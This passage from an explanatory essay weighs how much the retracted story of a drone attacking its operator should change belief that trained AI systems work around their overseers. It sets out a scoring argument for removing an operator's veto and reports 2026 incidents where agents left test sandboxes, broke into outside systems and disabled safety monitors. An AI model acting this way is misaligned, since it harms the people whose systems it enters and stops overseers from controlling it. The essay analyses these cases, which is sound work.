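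The size of the fall also depends on where the reader starts. In the earlier example with three explanations, the unconfirmed report raised E to 19% and, if it affected H only through E, raised H from 30% to about 36%. A reader who then learns that E is false has to lower H by more than six points, nearly all of which the report had added. A reader who leaves H at 36%, thinking that a refutation should change almost nothing, is still counting the refuted report as evidence.

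### When a false report can still count

The premise that R mattered only through E fails if people are more likely, or less likely, to tell the false story in a world where H is true. After a refuted report, the odds on H are:

odds of H given not-E and R = odds of H given not-E × P(R | H and not-E) / P(R | not-H and not-E)

Screening off requires the last ratio to be exactly 1. Suppose instead that, in cases without an incident, people tell the false story 1.2% of the time if H is true and 1% if H is false. The 2,940 cases where H is true produce about 35 false reports, and the 6,965 where it is false produce about 70. The probability of H is then 33.6%, which is higher than before anyone told the story. If people tell the story only 0.8% of the time when H is true, those cases produce about 24 false reports instead of 35, and the probability of H falls to 25.2%.

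Both shifts are more than ten times as large as the fall caused by the refutation. A ratio of about 1.015 would cancel that fall. This ratio therefore almost entirely determines whether a refuted story leaves H a little higher or lower than before, and nobody can estimate it to within a few per cent.

It could well be above 1. If H is true, engineers will often see trained systems dodge supervision, and they will make up hypothetical cases to explain it to others. If a colonel repeats one of these cases and forgets to say it is hypothetical, the resulting false report exists partly because H is true. A minor real incident can also grow into a major false one as people retell it.

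The likelihood ratio could also be below 1. Someone with a real case can simply describe it, so a speaker may invent an example because he has no real one, and real ones are scarcer if H is false. Secrecy complicates this, since an officer whose real cases are classified would also need a hypothetical one.

It would help to know where the thought experiment came from. Hamilton said only that it came from outside the military, and The War Zone was still asking for its exact context after the correction. The report has some connection to H if an engineer made the story up after watching a system cheat, but probably none if somebody made it up after watching a film. Even the engineer's version would be new evidence only to people who do not already know the cases behind it. If the engineer had in mind the Tetris program that paused the game, for example, a reader who has already counted that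 program as evidence should not count it again.

### Hamilton's remark as expert opinion

When Hamilton corrected the story, he also said that the Air Force did not "need to" run the test to see that the outcome was plausible. Refuting the story does not affect this opinion, which can serve as expert testimony about how such systems behave, even though he had withdrawn his account of the event.

Some commentators thought this was the important part. Forever Wars' *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws*, published on the day of the correction, argued that the Air Force's denial missed Hamilton's point. It compared the imaginary drone to a good pilot attacking air defences, who finds the obstacle and gets round it. The danger it described was less like Skynet than like a self-driving car that brakes when it changes lanes. Stratton and Kehrt, reporting for the military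 news site The War Horse, noted that Hamilton's correction had not ruled out the scenario.

His background gives the opinion some weight. He had helped develop a system that takes control of an F-16 to prevent a crash, which pilots had resisted, and he was working on a project to make six F-16s fly autonomously, so he had little professional reason to exaggerate the dangers of automation. But he had also just made an embarrassing mistake, and calling the scenario plausible made the mistake look smaller. He had already said in a 2022 interview that AI was easy to trick and could be "our downfall" if people handled it badly. Anyone who had read that interview could have predicted the remark, so it gave them little new evidence.

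Suppose an officer who withdraws such a story would call the outcome plausible 60% of the time if H is true and 50% of the time if H is false. The remark then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and raises the probability of H from 29.7% to 33.6%. By the rule about expected evidence, a retraction without the remark must lower that probability. Its ratio is 40 to 50, or 0.8, which would bring H down to 25.2%. A reader should therefore let the remark raise his confidence in H only if a retraction without it would have lowered his confidence.

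Hamilton's claim is also weaker than H, because he called one outcome plausible, while H is about what trained systems often do. Tuquero summarised him as saying that the scenario was possible, which is weaker still.

Other specialists gave reasons to doubt that such an attack would succeed in practice. Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering at the University of the West of England, told the BBC that designers always include a second, traditionally programmed computer that can shut down the first when it does something strange. An overseer with an independent cut-off is harder to work around. The War Zone asked why anyone would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could block such attacks completely. But Benjamin Boudreaux, who studies the ethics of new technology at the research organisation RAND, told Stratton and Kehrt that AI systems may do harmful and unintended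 things in situations they weren't trained for. All these opinions bear on H and none depends on the drone story, so a reader who relies only on Hamilton's opinion is selecting evidence on the basis of a false story.

### Informed listeners who did not object

The summit had more than 200 delegates from the armed services, industry, academia and the media. Robinson and Bridgewater described the question sessions as lively and robust but recorded no objection to Hamilton's account. They compared the account to a science fiction thriller but still presented it as fact. Someone might argue that people who knew the field would have found the story absurd if trained systems seldom worked around their overseers, and that since they didn't find it absurd, H probably fits their experience.

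The evidence that informed people accepted the story is weak. The summit ran two tracks at once, so many delegates may have missed the talk, and the recap covered only a selection of the talks. The BBC's reporter spent several hours speaking to experts in defence and AI, all of whom were very sceptical. One thought the story was missing "important context". Their scepticism counts against the claim that specialists believed Hamilton, but it is weak evidence about H, because an expert can doubt that this simulation took place as described and still think that such behaviour is common. Similarly, a delegate might accept the story out of respect for a colonel without having any view on trained systems in general.

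A deeper problem is that people may accept a story because they know it from films, in which case they would accept it whether or not H is true. The War Zone mentioned *WarGames* (1983) and *The Terminator* (1984) as well-known treatments of the same idea, and Stratton and Kehrt recalled that references to Skynet flooded social media.

This objection can weaken the evidence without eliminating it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that films alone make 60% of informed listeners ready to accept the story. If H is true, experience with real systems also persuades a tenth of the remaining 40%, for a total of 64%. The likelihood ratio of one listener's acceptance is then less than 1.07, and H rises from 29.7% to only about 31%. A second listener adds less than the first if both have seen the same films and heard of the same systems. If experience persuades nobody beyond those already persuaded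 by the films, the ratio is 1 and acceptance is not evidence for H.

Hamilton had presumably seen the films too, so the same doubt applies to his opinion. *WarGames*, in which a military computer treats nuclear war as a game to win, had already made the idea of a machine pursuing victory too literally familiar. But the step in his story where a penalty for one tactic pushes the drone towards another draws less on films and is closer to how engineers talk about reward training. An engineer who found the story credible because of that step provides better evidence than one who thought of Skynet, but knowing only that an engineer believed it doesn't tell us which reason he had. We would learn more if specialists readily believed a dull story, such as one about a warehouse robot that hid damaged parcels to protect its score.

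### Evidence that there is evidence

Hamilton's story may have been false but based on something real, such as tests he could not discuss. In that case, his telling it would be evidence that evidence for H exists somewhere. The philosopher Richard Feldman argued in 2007 that "evidence that there is evidence for P is evidence for P". He was writing about religious believers and atheists who each know that the other side has an insight it cannot share. In *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, Tal and Comesaña give the example of a news report that cancer researchers have found strong evidence linking cancer to frequent phone use, which should make a reader more confident of the link even without seeing the data.

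This seemingly obvious principle fails in some cases. Fitelson (2011), in *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*, imagines a card drawn at random from a standard pack. John knows which card it is, and we know only that it is black. Learning that it is black raises the chance that it is the ace of spades from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26. It is therefore more likely that John knows it is the ace of spades, which would prove that it is an ace. But the chance that the card is an ace is still 1 in 13, because learning that it is black doubled the chance of each black ace and ruled out the two red ones.

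A false story can have the same mixed effect. Hamilton's thought experiment makes it more likely that someone had worked out a vivid argument for H, and less likely that Hamilton had a real case he was free to describe. The two effects may cancel out, as they do with the aces.

Tal and Comesaña think Fitelson's example doesn't address the version of the principle that matters. The example concerns one particular piece of evidence, the ace of spades, while people usually care whether there is good evidence of any kind. Learning that the card is black does not make it more likely that John saw an ace of some suit, since the chance was 4 in 52 before and is 2 in 26 afterwards.

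But they found a counterexample to their preferred version too. Someone can learn from a single statement that there is evidence it rained in a certain place a million years ago, and that it did not rain there. A rumour that arrives with its correction has much the same structure, since the listener learns that a credible person said E happened and that E did not happen.

Tal and Comesaña would repair the principle by requiring that there be no defeater, a further fact that cancels the support the evidence would otherwise give. The exact form of the principle is still disputed. McCutcheon, in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, argues that two earlier objections to this repair fail, then offers a new one. In the drone story, the correction clearly defeats the support that R gave to E, but it is less clear whether it also defeats the inference that Hamilton had other evidence.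 He said that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, which removes the most obvious source of such evidence, but he may have seen unarmed systems misbehave.

Roche gives a case where the principle works well. A department head emails that a meeting is at 4:30 tomorrow, but a trusted colleague is confident that it is at 3:30 today. The hearer should take the earlier time more seriously, because the colleague has probably heard of a change or spotted a mistake in the email. His confidence is useful because it depends on the facts about the meeting, and it would be worthless if he always thought that meetings were today. The same doubt applies to people who believe in rogue machines, because films would lead many of them to that belief even if they had no evidence that others lack.

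Hamilton also said that nobody needed to run the experiment. This suggests that he reached his view by reasoning that anyone could repeat, which makes it less likely that he had hidden evidence. A hearer can examine that reasoning, so the fact that it convinced Hamilton adds little.

### How reliable the denial is

The 29.7% figure for H assumes that E is certainly false. But Full Fact could not verify which simulations the Air Force, or the organisations it works with, had run, so the denial is also testimony and needs its own likelihood ratio.

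The headquarters statement is weak evidence, because a press office that had never heard of a test at Eglin would deny it sincerely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that headquarters would deny a false story 95% of the time and a true one 80% of the time. If E was at 19% after the report, the denial lowers it only to about 16%. Hamilton's retraction is stronger evidence, because he knew what he had been describing. If he would withdraw a false story 80% of the time and a true one 20% of the time, allowing for pressure from his superiors, E falls to about 5%.

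If E keeps a 5% chance and the reports matter only through E, H is a weighted average of its two possible values:

0.05 × 63.2% + 0.95 × 29.7% = 31.4%

This is above the original 30%, even though the reader now thinks the story is almost certainly false. The reason is that E now has a probability of 5%, up from just under 1% before anyone told the story. The correction lowers H below its starting point only if it lowers E below its own. To lower E that far from 19%, the two statements together would have to be about 25 times as likely if the story was false as if it was true. A reader who trusts Hamilton's second account that much will end near 29.7%, and one who trusts it less can reasonably end slightly above 30%, so both end close to where they began.

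The fact-checks add little to the denial. Full Fact relied on the Air Force's statement and Hamilton's retraction, and PolitiFact's headline attributed its finding to an official. Neither had independent evidence of what happened at Eglin, so their verdicts only repeat what Hamilton and headquarters said.

The official explanations also differed slightly. Hamilton said he had misspoken, while spokesperson Ann Stefanek said his comments had been taken out of context, which put the fault on his listeners instead. She also said he had meant them to be "anecdotal", an odd word for a hypothetical, since an anecdote is usually about something that happened. Both agreed that no simulation took place, so these differences weaken that claim less than they weaken the account of how the story began.

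The denial is most reliable on the point that frightened people most, whether someone had really died. Forever Wars argued that the Air Force could not have hidden a real death for long, because the victim's name would have become public. A simulated death has no victim to name, so this argument does little to rule out a simulation.

Some readers distrust any denial because the Air Force would have issued one whether or not the story was true. If they are right, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the denial leaves E at 19% and does not raise it. Yudkowsky gives an old example of people ignoring this limit, described in 1631 by Friedrich Spee, a priest who had heard the confessions of condemned witches. Accusers took a wicked life as proof that a woman was guilty, and they took a virtuous life as proof too, because witches pretend to be good. Taking the silence of Hamilton's test wing on Thursday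 as a sign that the story was true, and then taking the denial as a sign of a cover-up, was the same mistake, because if silence supported the story, a denial had to count against it.

The wording of the denial also leaves open the possibility that a contractor or a university ran a similar simulation in which the drone found the tactic by itself. Stefanek spoke for the Department of the Air Force, and Hamilton said that the thought experiment came from outside the military. Both statements could be true, and E false, even if such a test took place. The test would matter about as much for H as one by the Air Force. If a reader gives this possibility a 3% chance, which is another invented figure, the probability of H is about 30.7% even though E is certainly false.

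## A false story as a reminder or a thought experiment

Some people who accepted the correction still found that the drone story had changed their minds, because it made them think through something they had never considered. Hamilton called the scenario a thought experiment, and people can learn from a thought experiment without observing anything. A false story can therefore improve someone's beliefs about the general claim (H) even if the report (R) is no evidence for it and the event (E) never happened. In practice, this learning is hard to separate from the after-effects of having believed the story.

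### The argument inside the drone story

Without the colonel and the missile sites, the story is a short argument about scoring:

1. The drone earns points for each target it destroys.
2. A human operator sometimes refuses a strike, and a refused strike earns nothing.
3. The penalty for getting rid of the refusals is smaller than the points they cost, or there is no penalty.
4. Some action open to the drone stops the refusals from reaching it, and it can still fire afterwards.
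5. During training, the system tries that action often enough for the scoring to reinforce it.

If all five steps hold, training will tend to produce a drone that removes the veto. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each target is worth 10 points and the operator will refuse four more strikes. The drone would miss out on 40 points. If attacking the operator carries a deduction of 25 points, the drone still gains 15 by doing it, but with a deduction of 100 it loses 60. If nobody has set a deduction for attacking the communication tower, that attack gains the full 40. This is why the drone in Hamilton's story changes targets after the trainers add a penalty.

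Every step depends on a designer's choices, including one in the fourth step that is easy to miss. In Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* (2023), a retelling on an aviation blog, the operator gives a final "go" or "no go" for each site. If the drone needed a "go" before it could fire, attacking the operator would prevent it from earning any more points. The argument works only if the drone treats silence as permission or can fire without permission.

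Will Roper, a former Air Force acquisitions chief, also rejected the fourth step. He had led a project to put a learning algorithm in charge of some functions on a U-2 spy plane. He told Knight (2023), in *The Military AI That Went Rogue (Only It Didn't)*, that the algorithm would not have the option of attacking its operator, just as a chess program cannot flip the board to avoid losing pieces. He expected military software to confine AI to safe zones, with proof that it could not leave them.

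Others objected to the scoring. A commenter in the MetaFilter thread *Wild stuff from this year's Royal Aeronautical Future Combat meeting* called such simple point scoring "hilariously inadequate" for anything beyond Atari games. The commenter blamed people who don't know how to build AI, and saw no sign of a machine out of control. *KILLER ROBOTS ON THE MARCH!!!* (2023), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, said that anyone who had read Isaac Asimov's robot stories as a child would see the need to stop a weapon from attacking its controller, but added that the military gets things wrong.

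The proposed fixes are less simple than they look. One commenter at Fear of Landing suggested giving the drone more points for obeying a refusal than for destroying a target. But with 12 points for obeying and 10 for a hit, the drone would score highest by proposing targets the operator was sure to refuse. Another commenter, with 20 years in software engineering, wanted the operator to award the points but warned that calling something "obvious" only means the speaker can see it.

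These objections are about whether a real system would meet the argument's conditions, not about its logic. They are good objections to H, the claim that trained systems *often* work around their overseers, because the five steps establish only that a system built in a certain way would have a reason to do so. We need the record of real systems to know how often anyone builds one that way.

### Yudkowsky on fictional evidence

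People who cite the drone story after its correction often say that it is still a good example. Yudkowsky objected to using fictional examples this way in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). When he tried to introduce advanced AI, more than half of his listeners began by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. None of them believed these stories were true, so he had to explain why they were still a bad starting point.

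His first reason is that a story is never an attempt to forecast, because a storyteller has to choose one outcome instead of spreading probability over many, as a forecaster can. He illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an ordinary crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. Authors also choose outcomes that are fun to watch. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning.

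The second reason concerns how a possibility comes to attention. Yudkowsky describes the future in *The Matrix* as a 100-bit proposition. One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a claim, so a 100-bit claim starts at odds of about 1 to 2^100. After 98 bits of evidence the odds are 1 to 4, and five more bits bring them to 8 to 1. Almost all the evidence is needed to single out the claim from the alternatives, and someone who begins by asking "*The Matrix*: yes or no?" has skipped that step. In the same way, a reader who asks whether military drones will kill their operators is considering one failure out of a great many because a storyteller selected it.

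A story also shapes which questions people ask. Yudkowsky's example is *The Matrix*, which suggests a long war between humans and robots, so people ask who will win and forget that AI could have many different kinds of mind. Doctorow would disagree with Yudkowsky about nearly everything else in the subject, but he makes a similar complaint about the drone story. He thinks fear of superintelligent AI mostly helps to sell it. In *Pluralistic* he calls the story "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that contains a commercial boast, and argues that talk of dangerously powerful machines distracts from bad software that decides who gets bail or credit.

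Yudkowsky's most useful observation is that people can treat a story as a historical case even when they don't believe it. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. Yet people who hear a proposal to build a very smart AI will ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as though the war had happened on another planet. Yudkowsky caught himself doing this when he defended a character in a Vernor Vinge novel by protesting that the man had lost most of his hardware, as if the loss were real.

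A related fallacy is to argue from imaginary evidence, as in claiming that there is a pot of gold at the end of the rainbow because you would find one if you went there. Hamilton's remark that nobody needed to run the experiment could lead readers into this mistake. He may have been right about the result, but he was still only predicting it, however sure he felt. A reader who already expected the drone to attack has no reason to become more confident after imagining that it did.

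### Possibilities that a reader had missed

The best-known reply is Wei Dai's *Fictional evidence vs fictional insight* (2010). Wei Dai accepts that fiction provides little evidence but argues that it can provide insight. A reasoner who had already worked out every consequence of what he knew would not need insight. People have limited time and memory, so they can fail to consider a possibility that deserved some probability all along. When a commenter asked why this should be called a prior probability, the answer was that the person's error lay in never considering the hypothesis, rather than in wrongly thinking that evidence had ruled it out.

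Suppose a safety reviewer estimates what will cause the next serious drone failure. She gives 50% to sensor errors, 30% to jamming, 15% to operator mistakes and 5% to "something else" (the numbers are invented). Then she reads Hamilton's story and realises that the drone might remove its operator's veto. That possibility was already part of "something else", so its probability should come out of that 5%. She can give it more only if she decides that her list was careless and left too little for causes she had not thought of. She may want to write down 20% because the story is vivid, but realising that such a failure is possible does not support that figure.

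Some of Wei Dai's readers doubted that fiction was the right place to look for insights. One argued that people would learn more by asking directly what could happen than by asking what would make an entertaining story. Another said that *1984* had seemed to offer an amazing new perspective but had left him too paranoid, and he later had to review what he had taken from it. Wei Dai left open how a reader learns to separate the insights from the distractions.

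*Learning from counterfactuals* (2020) defends a broader kind of learning, in which a person's reactions to disasters that never happened can inform later decisions. A reader replied that fictional evidence is as good as any other, as long as people are clear about what it is evidence of. On this view, a film is excellent evidence about the world of the film. Likewise, the drone story is evidence about Hamilton and his audience rather than about a drone, so it bears on R.

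### Disputes over argument by story, 2025–2026

Forum users were still linking to Yudkowsky's essay in the spring of 2026, but by then he had become a target of the same complaint. Two of the most widely read warnings about AI in 2025, the scenario *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relied heavily on stories. By January 2026 one forum critic had argued that a story only illustrates evidence and that somebody can always write another with a different ending. His example was a parable from the book in which a king threatens to kill any alchemist who fails to turn lead into gold, along with the alchemist's village, and many try anyway. The critic took the gold to stand for godlike AI, which he thinks nobody can build, but Yudkowsky and Soares meant it to stand for making such an AI safe.

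A second dispute concerned a dialogue by Yudkowsky in which two machines discuss what the creatures on a distant planet might become. The more cautious machine lists possibilities that the other should not rule out, and the planet turns out to be very like Earth. One reader called this a cheat because everyone knows what happened on Earth, so the cautious machine looks wise for guesses it had no grounds to make. A defender answered that the machine had claimed only that its companion was too confident, not that its own guesses were likely.

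The defender also offered a way to tell fair stories from unfair ones. A story in which a man prays and then wins the lottery is unfair, because most people who pray for a win don't get one. A story in which a man fails to build a table, takes a woodworking class and then succeeds is fair, because classes often help. The rule is sensible, but to apply it, a reader must already know from elsewhere how often such things happen. By this rule, the drone story is a fair illustration of H if trained systems often do something similar, so the story can't also be evidence that they do.

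### Thought experiments as arguments

Scientists have long learned from stories about things that never happened. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one and dropping them together. If heavier things fall faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair should also fall faster than the heavy stone alone because it weighs more. These predictions contradict each other, so Galileo could see without dropping any stones that something was wrong with the idea.

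The philosopher of science John Norton holds that thought experiments are just arguments, told with picturesque details that the conclusion does not need. Anyone can therefore rewrite a thought experiment as premises and a conclusion, and it justifies a belief only as far as that argument does. Rewriting the drone story this way gives the five steps, which do not depend on the missile sites, the tower, the colonel's rank, or whether anyone ran a simulation.

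Tamar Szabó Gendler replied in 1998 that rewriting a thought experiment as an argument can lose something. She pointed out that a determined follower of Aristotle could avoid the conclusion of Galileo's written argument, for instance by denying that two stones tied together have any definite natural speed, but someone who pictures the stones finds that denial absurd. In her view, imagining a particular case lets people use knowledge they have never put into words, and this can justify a new belief.

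The disagreement between Norton and Gendler matters for a reader who finds the drone story more convincing than the five steps. On Norton's view, the difference is unjustified and the reader should trust the steps. On Gendler's view, it might come from real knowledge that the reader has never put into words. Her defence works well for stones, because everybody has spent a lifetime handling solid objects. It might also work for an engineer who has closed one loophole in a scoring rule and watched a program find the next. Norton's advice is safer for most people who read about Hamilton's drone, because they had never trained an AI system and much of what they could picture came from films.

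### Learning without new observations

Wei Dai's perfect reasoner also appears in a puzzle about Bayes' rule. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explained a small drift in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers had known about for more than fifty years. Physicists counted this as strong support for the theory. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayes' rule seems to forbid it. If e is the drift and T the theory, people in 1915 were already certain of e, so:

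P(e | T) = P(e | not-T) = 1

The likelihood ratio is 1, and old evidence can never support a new theory.

Daniel Garber proposed a solution in 1983. Einstein's discovery in 1915 was that T implies e. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent such a discovery, because it assumes that a reasoner is logically omniscient, meaning certain of every logical truth from the start. Garber showed that a reasoner could consistently give the claim "T implies e" a probability between 0 and 1. Learning the implication can then raise the probability of T, although his proof does not show that it must.

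A reader of the drone story may be in a similar position. He knows that trained systems exploit their scoring, and he knows that armed drones have human supervisors, but he has never put the two together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he gives a 40% chance to the claim that the five-step argument holds for realistic designs. He would put H at 45% if it does and at 20% if it doesn't:

0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 20% = 30%

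If he works through the steps and is convinced they hold, he should move from 30% to 45%, although he has observed nothing. If Roper's objection persuades him that they fail, he should move to 20%. The rule about expected evidence applies to reasoning too, so a reader cannot count the argument as support for H if it succeeds but ignore it if it fails.

A specialist who worked through the same argument years ago has already settled on one of those two figures, so she learns nothing from the story. Two people who agree on every fact about the Air Force can therefore rightly differ in how strongly they react to the same false story.

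### Would a hypothetical have changed as much?

A reader can separate insight from leftover belief in the story by asking how much it would have changed their mind if Hamilton had presented it as a hypothetical from the start. The reader can keep that much of the change but should withdraw any excess, because it came from believing E.

Suppose the reader who began at 30% believed the story on Thursday evening and went up to 60%. He thinks that the same scenario, presented as imaginary, would have convinced him of the five steps and raised him to 45%. After the correction he should drop to about 45%. Staying at 60% would mean counting an event that did not happen, while going back to 30% would mean discarding a sound argument because he learned it from a false story.

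The imagined version should have the same speaker, because Hamilton's opinion that the outcome was plausible would have carried some weight in a hypothetical too. The reader should also imagine paying it the same attention. Most people would have skipped a colonel's hypothetical, but thousands read this one because they thought it was news. If they followed the argument properly, they can keep what they learned, even though they read it for a mistaken reason.

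The test requires people to guess how they would have reacted, and they may flatter themselves. They can partly correct for this by describing the scenario as a hypothetical to a friend who never heard the rumour and seeing how much the friend's concern changes.

In Pluralistic, Doctorow passes the test while rejecting the story completely. He still describes it as a standard case of reward hacking, in which a system maximises its score by cheating, and as a fairly good argument against autonomous weapons. The writer at Lawyers, Guns & Money fails the test, at least in how she treats other people's concern. She expected the correction to miss some people who had seen the original, and thought this might not be so bad, since people who believe AI is dangerous may help control it. Some of those people would be worried only because they believed in a simulation that never took place.

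### Reminders and double counting

A story can also be useful to someone who learns nothing new from it, because people forget facts or don't give them proper weight. After being reminded, the person should arrive at the probability they would have reached by considering all the facts carefully.

Suppose a reader's odds on H were 1 to 4 before he learned any of three facts. The first is that a program in a boat-racing game kept crashing its boat because crashes earned points. The second is Doctorow's example of a robot vacuum cleaner that avoided bumping its front sensor by driving backwards into the furniture. The third is that competent engineers give dangerous machines independent cut-offs. Suppose also that the facts are independent, with invented likelihood ratios of 2, 1.5 and 0.6. The table shows what happens when he forgets some facts or counts them twice.

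| What the reader takes into account | Odds on H | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three facts, once each | 0.45 | 31% |
| Only the cut-offs | 0.15 | 13% |
| Only the boat and the vacuum cleaner | 0.75 | 43% |
| All three, with the boat and the vacuum cleaner counted twice | 1.35 | 57% |
| All three, with the boat and the vacuum cleaner counted three times | 4.05 | 80% |

If he had forgotten the boat and the vacuum cleaner, and the drone story reminds him of them, he can rightly raise his estimate from 13% to 31% even though he has observed nothing new. But if he counts the same two cases again when he hears the story a month later, he reaches 57%, and after a third telling 80%. Each retelling feels like the first because the two cases are relevant every time they come to mind.

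The third row shows a less obvious mistake. The reader hasn't counted anything twice, but a story about a rogue drone reminds people of misbehaving machines and seldom of the engineers who installed a cut-off switch. To use the story fairly, he has to find the facts on the other side himself. It also helps to write down the estimate and the facts behind it. When the next story arrives, he can check whether it reminds him of anything missing from the list. If it doesn't, the estimate should stay the same.

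### Gut reactions that lag behind stated beliefs

A false story can frighten someone who already accepted the argument behind it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a closely related problem in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had worked on AI risk for years and expected language models to improve quickly, yet when he tried the latest ones, he had a gut reaction as if he had learned something new. He reacted similarly to a paper about 25 artificial characters living in a simulated town, although a year earlier he would have called such an experiment very likely. He already had the information, but his gut feelings hadn't reflected it. He calls recognising these moments "noticing your non-confusion", a phrase he borrows from Trevor Levin.

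Carlsmith shows how this can make a person's probabilities inconsistent. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, then years away, will be "scary smart". If he saw such a model, he would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. His probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But GPT-6 feels remote, so he guesses that seeing such a model would raise his estimate only to 20%, which makes his overall figure 18%. He would then agree that, if the model proves scary, he will sell a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe for $30. If it does, he will value the ticket at $50 but have to sell it for $30.

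He found the same kind of mistake in his own work. In a 2021 report he had put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by then at 65%. Together these figures implied that he would be only about 8% worried if the systems arrived. On reflection he expected to be far more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

The drone story differs from these cases because the language models were real, while readers of the rumour reacted to something that had not happened. They may still have learned something about themselves from their reaction. Suppose a reader had always put H at 30% but felt a shock at the story. He cannot tell from the shock alone whether he had reached that figure with care. If he had, it already allowed for such incidents, and his concern should rise to match it. If he had guessed it while the danger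 felt remote, the shock is a reason to work it out again.

He can learn more by asking how he would have reacted to a confirmed incident. In the earlier example, confirmation raised the probability of H from 30% to 63%. If he raised it to 80% on Thursday evening while treating the story as certain, either he overreacted or the likelihoods behind the 63% were wrong. He can check this just as well on Friday, because the answer does not depend on what the Air Force did.

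Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self, who will have seen more, but he makes an exception for known biases. A person with a phobia of flying can predict that a crash will seem much more likely once he is on the plane, but he should not raise his estimate in advance. Carlsmith also cites the researcher Katja Grace's suggestion that people's estimates swing from day to day because they can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once. An alarming story changes which part of the evidence they have in mind.

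Anyone who follows AI news can safely predict that another story like Hamilton's will make them more worried for a while. Readers who expect to stand by that extra worry even after a correction have a reason to adopt it now. Those who expect to drop it within a week should treat it as Carlsmith treats the fear of flying.

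## Base rates: how often such events happen and such rumours prove true

How much an alarming story about AI should worry us depends on how often AI systems do the kind of thing it describes and how often such stories prove accurate. Either rate can be much higher than the other. Misbehaviour may be common even though most rumours about it are false, because inventing a story takes little effort. It may also be rare, with nearly every report of it true because the only people who report it are engineers with records of the event.

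### The record in 2023

When Hamilton gave his talk, the best-known record of trained systems finding unwelcome ways to score was *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a list kept by the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna. She gathered cases from several older lists and took submissions from readers, checking whether each one fitted the definition. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, as when a student who is rewarded for good homework copies a classmate's. Krakovna wanted clear hacks and left out solutions that were merely poor.

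The list had examples of this behaviour from many kinds of system, including programs produced by simulated evolution rather than trained on rewards. It could not be used to work out how often the behaviour occurs, because engineers whose programs behaved as intended had nothing to submit, so nobody knew how many uneventful training runs there were for each entry. A reader in June 2023 could be sure that trained systems sometimes cheat, but not whether they do so in one run in ten or one in ten thousand. As with the Tetris program, a case of cheating also did not have to involve the overseers that the general claim (H) is about.

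### The disclosures of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. An agent is an AI program that carries out a task by itself over many steps. Five days later OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, said its own models had done this during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models had left the closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to get the test's answers.

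OpenAI let in outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked on its premises for a total of six days. They state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that, apart from exceptions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. People had previously thought that one or two agents were involved in the Hugging Face incident, but the investigators counted about 700 over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

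Anthropic then searched its own records and reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. In the most serious case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, recounts that the news site The Information reported a similar incident involving Meta on 6 August and that Meta confirmed it the same day.

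The evidence for these events is far stronger than the evidence for the drone story, though its quality varies. For the Hugging Face incident, the victim, the company responsible and the outside investigators all agree. Anthropic is the main source for its own account, and it was still arranging a review by METR when it published. Meta's account comes from a spokesperson and from Irregular, the firm that ran the test.

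More disclosures followed in the autumn. In *Import AI 472* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, describes about 18,000 posts that agents calling themselves OpenAI's had left on a German website. Researchers then found ten more such sites, but according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), OpenAI had acknowledged only the German one and nobody had traced most of the others to any company. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* covers a report OpenAI made in October that two agents doing ordinary internal coding work had switched off or weakened the tools meant to catch misbehaviour. This is very close to what H describes.

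### What the incidents are evidence of

Few people dispute that these events took place, but people disagree about what they show about AI systems. What the events show also differs from one incident to another.

Anthropic's three cases began with human error. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open, and the models mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. Irregular had provided the environment for both Anthropic's and Meta's tests. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* reports that Irregular traced Meta's incident to the same problem and said that no model had escaped. Because the four incidents share one cause, counting them as separate signs of rebellious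 AI repeats the error of counting every article about Hamilton as a new witness.

The models' behaviour after they saw signs that their targets were real is more relevant to H, and it was mixed. The oldest of Anthropic's three models recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on in all four runs. Another suspected that its target was real but then convinced itself otherwise, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three isolated cases.

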